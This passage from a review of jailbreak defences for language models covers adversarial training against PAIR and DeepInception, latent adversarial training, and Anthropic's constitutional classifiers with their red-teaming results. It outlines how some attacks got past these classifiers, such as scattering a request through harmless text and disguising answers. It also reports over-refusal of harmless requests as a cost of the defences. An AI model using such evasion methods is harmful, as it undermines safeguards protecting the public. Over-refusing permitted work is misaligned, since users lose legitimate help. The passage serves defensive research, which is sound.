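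With other ways of finding the suffix, the relationship held for only some models. In some of the exceptions, training had already brought the success rate close to zero. Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that use no suffix. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, while DeepInception frames the request as fiction. The table gives the success rates on 100 harmful requests.

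| Attack and chat model | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens | Trained on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training helped against both of these new attack families. Against PAIR, though, lengthening the suffixes beyond 5 tokens made little consistent difference. More data of the same kind apparently stopped helping while a quarter to a half of the attacks still worked.

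Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. Training also made the models' ordinary answers worse, though they still won close to half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. That comparison measures general quality and could miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Attacking the activations instead of the text

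Latent adversarial training avoids the search for text altogether. A language model converts a prompt into lists of numbers, its activations, and each layer passes these on to the next. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at one layer for a harmful request $x$. In its basic form, the method minimizes

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,-\log p_\theta\big(\text{refusal}\mid h(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

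together with an ordinary loss on harmless requests. Activations are continuous, so the inner maximum can follow the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. The developer needs harmful requests and suitable refusals, but no one has to write or search for a jailbreak. The hope is that attacks with very different wording change the activations in similar ways, so that resisting one perturbation protects against several families.

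Howe and colleagues describe such methods as more efficient than the text search they used, and suggest that the methods might shift the balance towards the defender. In their experiments, an attacker could cancel out a doubling of adversarial training compute by less than doubling the compute used for the attack. They did not test latent training, so its effect on that balance is unknown.

The main difficulty is choosing the perturbation budget. Fu and colleagues point out that if each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, replacing one token with another is a move of length $\sqrt2$. Any smaller budget therefore covers no actual change to the text. A budget of $\sqrt2$ covers every replacement, but the model must then also learn to resist countless blends of tokens that cannot appear in real text. Deeper in the network, there is no such simple distance to guide the choice.

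Sharma and colleagues doubt that methods based on a model's internals, when used alone, can match separate classifiers. A related method, representation rerouting, retrains a model so that harmful requests no longer lead to usable activations. It substantially improved robustness, but Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

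Sharma and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, first tried fine-tuning a chat model on successful attacks. The refusals did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. They turned instead to separate classifiers that check the user's prompt and the model's answer, and had language models write most of the training data:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of rules describing forbidden content and similar but permitted content, such as school chemistry.
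2. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category.
3. Language models and other tools translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples.
4. A further model receives descriptions of known kinds of jailbreak and writes new ones.
5. The developers fine-tune the classifiers on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless conversations.

Unlike images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10, these examples bring in outside knowledge, both from the people who wrote the rules and from the language models' training text.

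Classifiers trained on larger subsets of the synthetic data detected substantially more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. Adding more kinds of transformation also generally helped, in a test that used a quarter of the data. The curves use relative amounts of data, so they don't show how many examples would be enough.

The main automated test used 5,681 attacks built from techniques missing from the training transformations, including some new jailbreaks. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the chat model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. This test is better evidence about new families of attacks than a test with a different cipher, although the researchers assembled the attacks automatically and no attacker adapted them to this system. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations),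 with a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

People attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no one could have deployed it.

### Where tests stood in 2026

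Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two families of attack that soon got past the design. One scatters pieces of a request through harmless text. The other disguises the answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside the question, which the classifier checking the answers could not see. Such attacks have a drawback for the attacker, since two of them reduced a chat model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

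The fix did not require more examples of these attacks. Cunningham and colleagues applied their usual prompt classifier, with no special training, to the question and answer together. They later added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one. Paid testers attacked each version, and the table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

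| System | Prompts from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, each reading both | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, a difference this favourable to the second would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The second system also used a larger model to check the answers, so reading both texts may not explain the whole improvement.

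No paid tester found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The final version adds classifiers that read the chat model's own activations. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got all eight answers in full detail. Anthropic ran these tests on its own system, and they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
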